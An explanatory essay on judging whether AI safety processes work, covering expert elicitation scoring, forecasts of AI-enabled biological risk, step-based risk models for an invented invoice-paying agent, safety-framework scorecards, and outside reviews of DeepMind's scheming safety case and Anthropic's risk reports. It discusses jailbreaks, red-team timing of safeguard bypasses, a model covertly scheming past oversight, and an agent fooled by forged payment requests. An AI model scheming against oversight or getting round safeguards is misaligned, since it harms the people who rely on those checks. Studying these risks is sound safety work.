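Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain the scoring. For each question, the expert gives a low figure, a middle figure and a high figure. The expert should see a 5 per cent chance that the truth is below the low figure, a 50 per cent chance that it is below the middle one and a 95 per cent chance that it is below the high one. Over many questions, the truth should therefore fall into the four intervals that these figures create 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time. The method measures the departure from this pattern as

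D = 2M × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

where M is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of answers that fell into each interval and pᵢ is the share that should have. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Hanea and Nane give examples with ten questions:

| Expert | Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | D | Calibration score |
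|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.39 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

Expert C's ranges should have contained the truth about nine times in ten but did so only four times. The gap between A and B means much less. B's answers differ from A's only in four middle figures, which happened to be exactly right, but the formula counts them as too high. Hanea and Nane consider both A and B well calibrated and advise against reading much into such differences.

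An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the method also gives each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. It multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight. Suppose A, B and C have information scores of 1, 1.5 and 2.5, and estimate that Brindle's review reduces the risk by 20, 30 and 80 per cent. A simple average gives 43 per cent. The weighted average is about 24 per cent, because C, the most confident and least reliable expert, gets less than 1 per cent of the weight.

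Most experts do badly on seed questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, examined 49 studies and found that only 133 of the 516 experts had a calibration score above the usual 5 per cent threshold. They tested the weights by calculating them from about four-fifths of the seed questions in each study and trying them on the rest. The weighted combination scored better than an equally weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies because it gave narrower ranges. Its calibration was slightly worse on average (0.43, against 0.54).

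Cooke invented the method, and these tests used the method's own scoring rule. Rae and Alexander describe an objection from Bolger and Rowe, who argue that seed questions mainly reward skill at expressing uncertainty, so someone who knows little about the subject could outscore an expert. Cooke replies that the weights are supposed to reward calibration, and he sees no reason why calibration on the seed questions wouldn't carry over to the questions that matter.

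Doing well on seed questions, whose answers are known, is better evidence that an expert will judge the questions of interest well when the two sets are alike. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement* used the method to estimate outcomes of surgery for obstetric fistula, a childbirth injury. Hospitals could in principle observe these outcomes, such as the rate of long-term disability. For an AI catastrophe, Brindle could write seed questions about ordinary frauds, but it would have to assume that people who judge frauds well also judge catastrophes well.

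### What experts think AI safeguards would achieve

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported estimates from 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, and fell to 0.4 per cent if a package of safeguards was added to that scenario.

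These medians imply that the package would reduce the total risk by

(1.25 − 0.4) / 1.25 = 68 per cent.

It would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or 89 per cent. These figures are calculated from group medians, so it may be that no individual expert expected a reduction of exactly that size.

Under the package, the most capable models would have to be proprietary, so that nobody could download and alter them, and developers would have to protect them against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals. Major economies would also require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. An AI developer controls only some of these measures. If DNA screening accounted for most of the expected benefit, a developer that cited the 68 per cent as evidence for its own safety process would mostly be taking credit for the screening.

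In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study of a wider range of dangers, with 272 experts taking part. The experts estimated the probability that each of 24 AI risks would lead to a catastrophe within five years, meaning more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage of another kind, such as to democracy. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing such a catastrophe if organisations and governments carried on as usual. Five stayed above 10 per cent even if organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. These were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

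The study's figures imply sizeable reductions even for some of these five:

| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigations | Implied reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

It is hard to know which policies the experts thought would produce these reductions. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations brief, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. One might have been thinking of tests before release and another of an international treaty. For all 24 risks, the experts expected less severe harm with mitigations, and chance can't explain such a consistent difference. This shows only that they believe mitigations would help, and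 Saeri and colleagues describe the probabilities as a summary of belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

### How accurate the experts were

Nobody can check most of these estimates. If no epidemic occurs in 2028, forecasts of 0.1 per cent and 1 per cent will both look reasonable. A randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site provided a rare chance to score experts on a closely related question.

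Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that model the process of producing a virus in a laboratory. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

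Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists had predicted them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts:

| | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
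| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the error for the group with AI. With four successes among 77 people, the true success rate could plausibly be roughly 1 to 13 per cent, and even the superforecasters' median was above that. The virologists, who knew most about the work, did worst, although 17 people are too few to conclude much about virologists in general. Every group's median was too high, so averaging the groups could not have corrected the error.

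The ratio between the two conditions can matter more than either success rate when judging a safety measure, and the trial is much less decisive about the ratio. Hong and colleagues combined data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made people about 1.3 times as likely to complete the core tasks, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.7 to 2.35. The forecasts implied a ratio of 2.3, just inside that interval. The virologists, who were furthest off on the success rates, came closest to the estimated ratio. That may be luck, but people can misjudge how often something happens and still have a fair idea of how much a change would affect it.

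Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Because experts underestimated AI on this test but overestimated it in a real laboratory, raising or lowering every estimate would not correct both errors. The laboratory trial also used models from mid-2025, so its result is a poor guide to how much current models would help.

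Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Parry and colleagues also found that the estimates moved closer together, but the forecasters had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result, so some of this agreement may have come from copying.

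### When to trust experts on safety

Rae and Alexander argue that expert judgement plausibly deserves special weight only when it concerns a well-understood local mechanism. A structural engineer can work out whether a beam will hold because the relevant physics is known. Similarly, an engineer who has read the code can judge whether Brindle's payment block will stop a transfer to an unverified account. But how often AI agents will cause catastrophes depends on fraudsters, clients, regulators and models that don't exist yet.

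People also need feedback to learn to make good judgements. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone who estimates the risk of a catastrophe may never find out whether the estimate was accurate. Rae and Alexander report that experts in such situations tend to be more confident than lay people without being more accurate.

Some systems have a target failure rate too low for anyone to check. An expert who estimates the risk of such a system is, in practice, endorsing its design and the process behind it. Brindle therefore can't use such an estimate as evidence that its review works.

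*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues more broadly that people should ask for evidence behind forecasts of AI catastrophe, just as they would if someone put the chance of aliens landing within ten years at 80 per cent. The paper also warns that people tend to trust a risk estimate more when it comes as a number, even if there is no sound method behind it.

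The usual reply is that decision-makers can't avoid relying on judgement. Colson and Cooke (2018) write in *Expert Elicitation* that the use of expert judgement in science and decision making is inevitable, and that formal elicitation is needed where data and models fall short. Brindle has to either keep its review or drop it. If managers refuse to estimate the benefit, they will still act on some belief about it that nobody else can examine.

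A rough estimate can settle a decision. Suppose the review costs £100,000 a year and a catastrophe would cost £20 million. The review pays for itself if it lowers the annual probability of a catastrophe by more than 0.5 percentage points. If the experts' estimates of the reduction range from 1 to 8 points, the experts disagree eightfold, but every estimate is high enough to justify keeping the review. If the estimates range from 0.1 to 3 points, they don't settle the question. Even in the first case, the true reduction could lie outside the experts' range, just as the result of the laboratory trial fell outside many forecasters' ranges.

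Rae and Alexander suggest that organisations still consult experts, but more to describe risks than to measure them. They also suggest treating disagreement among experts as a sign of uncertainty. Brindle could ask its panel which faults the review is likely to miss and why. Engineers could then plant faults of that kind and see whether the reviewers find them.

### Models that break the risk into steps

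Instead of asking for the probability of a catastrophe directly, an organisation can ask about the steps that lead to one. Murray and colleagues developed a method of this kind for AI and tried it out on cyberattacks. They choose representative scenarios, break each into steps and estimate the risk without AI. They then pick measurable indicators, usually benchmark scores, and ask experts how each step would change if a model could do tasks of a given difficulty. Finally, they combine the answers:

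expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × harm per success.

The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of the individual steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded. Suppose 50 criminal groups each send Brindle's clients 20 forged payment requests a year, or 1,000 in total, and the panel expects the hazard review to make the agent harder to fool:

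| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Forgery gets past the email filter | 20% | 20% |
| Forgery fools the agent | 5% | 2% |
| Payment gets past the payment filter | 10% | 10% |
| Expected frauds per year | 1 | 0.4 |

If each fraud costs £50,000, the review saves £30,000 a year. The questions are now closer to the local mechanisms that Rae and Alexander think experts can judge. Brindle can also replace some of the guesses with measurements, for example by sending the agent test forgeries.

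The estimated reduction of 60 per cent depends only on the agent's row. If there were 100 forgeries a year instead of 1,000, the saving would drop to £3,000, but the reduction would still be 60 per cent. This no longer holds if criminals respond to the review. Some might give up, which would make the review more effective, while others might telephone the client instead, which the model doesn't include. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although more people would presumably try an attack that usually works.

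Errors in the steps multiply. If each of the three probabilities could be half or double the estimate, the result could be up to eight times too high or too low. Murray and colleagues account for this with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each input from the experts' ranges and recalculates the result. If the errors were independent, many would cancel, and most results would fall within a factor of about three. But someone who is too optimistic about one step is probably too optimistic about the others, so they take all the values in each run from the same expert. This doesn't correct a mistake that the whole panel shares.

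Adding more steps makes each question easier to answer but increases the chance of leaving out a way to succeed. It also takes more work. Murray and colleagues say a single risk model can require up to a month of part-time work from experts who know both AI and the field in question, so they have tried using AI models in place of some experts. The AI's estimates were similar across different benchmarks of the same ability, which suggests they are consistent but not that they are accurate.

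In another check, the researchers asked a cybersecurity expert to review 12 probabilities, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it involved only one person, and he may have noticed that the false figures conflicted with the accepted view, which could itself be wrong. The researchers would like to register predictions before future trials of how much AI helps people, which would test their models as Active Site's trial tested the forecasters.

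Risk models can also combine expert estimates with tests of safeguards. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose that a red team measure how long it takes to get past an AI assistant's safeguards. Experts estimate how long people who want to misuse the assistant would keep trying, and the developer calculates the risk with and without the safeguards.

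Suppose the safeguards raise the time needed from a day to a month. Experts might estimate that 90 of 100 would-be misusers would give up after a week and the other ten would persist for several months, so the safeguards would stop 90. If 40 would actually persist that long, the safeguards would stop only 60. The red team's measurement of the time needed is the same in both cases, so if a developer publishes it separately from the experts' estimates, outsiders can recalculate the risk using their own estimates of how persistent misusers are.

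## How AI developers' safety frameworks have been judged so far

Outsiders judging an AI developer's safety process usually have to start from what the developer publishes. Some researchers score published safety frameworks against a list of good practices. Others examine the argument for a single safety claim, occasionally with access to confidential evidence. Neither approach measures how many accidents a framework prevents.

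### Scores for published frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For example, a framework gets points if it names an executive responsible for risk. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

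The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on each criterion. Suppose one company scores 60 and 10 per cent on two equally weighted criteria, and another scores 20 and 50. Each averages 35 per cent, but a company that copied the better practice on each criterion would score 55. For the real frameworks the ceiling was 54 per cent, three times the median. Most companies could therefore raise their scores a lot by adopting commitments their competitors have already made.

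| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. Brindle, the invented company whose AI agent pays invoices, might set its limit at one client in 10,000 losing its account balance in a year. Real frameworks often use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving a way to measure them, so nobody can check whether the company stayed within its limit.

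Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written frameworks, and they acknowledge that practice may differ. A company with careful engineers and a short framework would score badly. The law may also discourage precise promises. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. A company that says it "may consider" a pause therefore takes less legal risk than one that promises to pause, but it gets a lower score.

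### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers practice as well as promises. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Its 37 indicators include outside testing before release, protection for whistleblowers and results on safety benchmarks. Seven experts graded the companies in six domains, using their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades. These are the overall results and two of the six domains:

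| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | D− |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | C− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

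The grades partly reflect how much a company discloses. The experts used public documents and companies' answers to a survey, and the five companies that answered the survey have the highest scores. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the experts more evidence they can give credit for, and taking part is itself one of the indicators.

Anthropic came first in both assessments. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the index did not judge frameworks under the same four headings that Stelling and colleagues used. Anthropic's framework also scored very differently in the two, with a B− in one and 34 per cent in the other. Revisions to the framework may explain part of the difference. Neither score measures how much risk remains.

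The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if a model approaches a danger limit. It calls companies' stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

### Do higher scores mean fewer accidents?

Neither scorecard compares its scores with accident rates, which for chatbots and agents are usually unknown.

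Even with perfect accident data, there are too few companies for a simple comparison of grades and accident rates. The correlation would have to be about −0.67 or stronger to be statistically significant with nine companies, or about −0.58 or stronger with twelve. A strong correlation could also arise because the companies with the best engineers both write better frameworks and have fewer accidents.

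The index's overall grade also includes an indicator of how companies have handled major safety incidents. A study comparing overall grades with incidents would need to leave that indicator out, because otherwise it would partly be comparing incidents with themselves.

It would be more informative to check whether accidents later fall more at companies whose scores rise than at companies whose scores stay the same. Thirty-five of the institute's 37 indicators carry over from the previous edition, which makes this comparison easier. But a company that improves its framework often changes its models at the same time, so the accident rate would reflect both.

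### An outside review of a DeepMind safety case

A scorecard can record that a company has published a safety case, but checking whether the case's argument holds takes a close reading. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes one such review, which took six reviewers about four person-months.

Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model would have to match the stealth of the most skilled humans and also understand its own situation to cause such harm. Its tests suggested that Gemini could not do both.

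The reviewers doubted that a model would need so much stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm, and that similar oversight would stop a less stealthy model. The reviewers' best counterexample is the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when one faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers. The outage required no stealth, because the update went out through a trusted channel and the usual controls didn't stop it.

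The reviewers' other example is weaker. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software release, but the reviewers' financial threshold for severe harm was $1 billion. They had written their own definition because DeepMind had not provided one.

They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did poorly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the more important claim that Gemini lacked the dangerous abilities in actual use. DeepMind had also left unclear what "internal deployment" covered. It could have meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, and an undetected fault could do far more damage if the whole company used the model.

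The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case when deciding to deploy Gemini or had written it only as research. If DeepMind did not use it in that decision, the safety case can't have prevented an accident by changing the decision, even if its argument was good.

They looked for reasons to think the system unsafe, to counter the developer's bias towards its own argument. They had little contact with DeepMind, so some of what they found missing may exist in internal documents. Their findings don't show that Gemini was dangerous, because it could have been safe even if DeepMind's argument for its safety was poorly supported.

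### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of how people used the models. METR (2026), a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". More importantly, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of that research.

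METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. An evaluator who recorded only whether the two organisations agreed would have missed all these faults.

By Anthropic's next report, in August, the speed-up had become the main issue. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company's policy sets a threshold for it, which is reached if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment.

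*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the company's central estimate was just under 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

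In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The measurement was far too imprecise to show whether a factor of 1.97 was really below 2. According to Brinsa, METR's main analysis found that scores on a combined set of benchmarks were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. A framework with a threshold of 2 therefore also needs a rule for what the company does when it can't tell whether the threshold has been met. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might soon meet the threshold, but Cotra concluded from METR's report that it already had.

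METR also had to work out how much of the speed-up came from AI, which is as hard as working out how much of a fall in accidents comes from a safety process. It ruled out faster growth in computing power as an explanation and estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase by October, a figure it called subjective. Anthropic's progress had been relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which could make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

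Readers have to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under stricter terms for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR expects different terms in future. But a company's veto makes a favourable published review weaker evidence, because readers might never have seen an unfavourable one.

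### The case for borrowed standards

Stelling and colleagues chose criteria from older industries partly because aviation and nuclear power have used such practices to manage risks for decades. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case also cite other industries. They argue that tests of a model are not enough without evidence about how the company works, and note that aviation, car making, nuclear power and medical devices never rely on product tests alone.

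The argument for borrowing established safety practices from older industries is strongest for catastrophes. Those industries improved their practices by learning from accidents, but some AI accidents could be irreversible. AI developers that borrow the practices might benefit from those lessons without having the accidents first.

Long use doesn't show that a safety practice works. Studies of certified safety management systems suggest that these systems reduce injuries by perhaps 10 per cent, possibly less, and nobody has measured how much software safety standards reduce accidents. Airlines and regulators also investigate crashes and change their rules afterwards, so a company that copies the rules but not the investigations may miss what made the rules useful. Standards borrowed from other industries are a sensible starting point because they give outsiders something definite to check.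 But developers should treat their effect on accidents as unknown.

### Records that would make evaluation possible

Much of the evidence needed to measure that effect is impossible to reconstruct years later. Developers would have to start recording it now, before anyone has designed a study. For Brindle, the records might look like this:

| Record | What Brindle would write down | What an evaluator could learn |
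|---|---|---|
| Dated process changes | The day the full hazard review replaced the light one | Whether accident rates changed afterwards |
| Faults found at each stage | Each fault, how serious it was, when it arose and which step caught it | Which steps catch faults that others miss |
| Releases delayed or altered | What the review changed, with a copy of the rejected version | Whether the review affects decisions |
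| Exposure | Tasks per month, by model version and size of payment | Accident rates instead of counts |
| Predictions | The chance of a serious fraud in the next three months | Whether reviewers judge risk well |

Anthropic's August report lists changes to the company's policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Stelling and colleagues want companies to explain such changes as well as list them, because otherwise outsiders can't easily tell a reasonable update from a weaker commitment.

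Companies should also record when a safeguard stops working. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content). An unnoticed gap can act as an accidental ablation, a test with the safeguard removed. Suppose Brindle's payment filter failed for eleven months. If the agent made 30 bad payments per million tasks during the gap and 12 per million before and after it, the filter was probably preventing about 18 per million. Brindle's staff wouldn't have been more careful to compensate, because they didn't know about the failure. But fraudsters might have noticed and sent more forgeries, which would make this estimate too high.

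If Brindle's engineers find 45 faults before release and 15 afterwards, they have caught 75 per cent of the known faults in time. This share would also rise if they stopped searching after release, so Brindle should record how long they search at each stage.

A rejected version is especially valuable because Brindle can still test it. Suppose the review sends back a version that pays 12 of 1,000 forged invoices, and the repaired version pays 3. If fraudsters send 5,000 forgeries a year, the repair prevents about 45 bad payments a year, provided the test forgeries resemble real ones. Brindle should credit the review with all 45 only if engineers would otherwise have missed the fault. Before showing engineers the review's findings, Brindle could ask which faults they already plan to fix.

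Suppose Brindle's reviewers predict that each of 20 releases has a 10 per cent chance of a serious fraud within three months. If they are right, about two releases should have one. If eight do, the reviewers almost certainly underestimated the risk, because with a true risk of 10 per cent and independent releases, eight or more would have one only about once in 2,400 times.

Good predictions of this kind show that reviewers understand the risk, but not that the reviewers are reducing it. Brindle should also predict the effect of each process change, for example that a new test will cut bad payments from 12 per million tasks to 8. Writing each prediction down beforehand prevents managers from searching through 20 measures afterwards and reporting the one that improved.

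Companies may not want to publish such records. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case suggest that developers at least disclose that confidential evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. Brindle could give its predictions to an auditor on the day it makes them. The auditor would have to keep all of them, because a company that reveals only its successful predictions can look accurate by luck.
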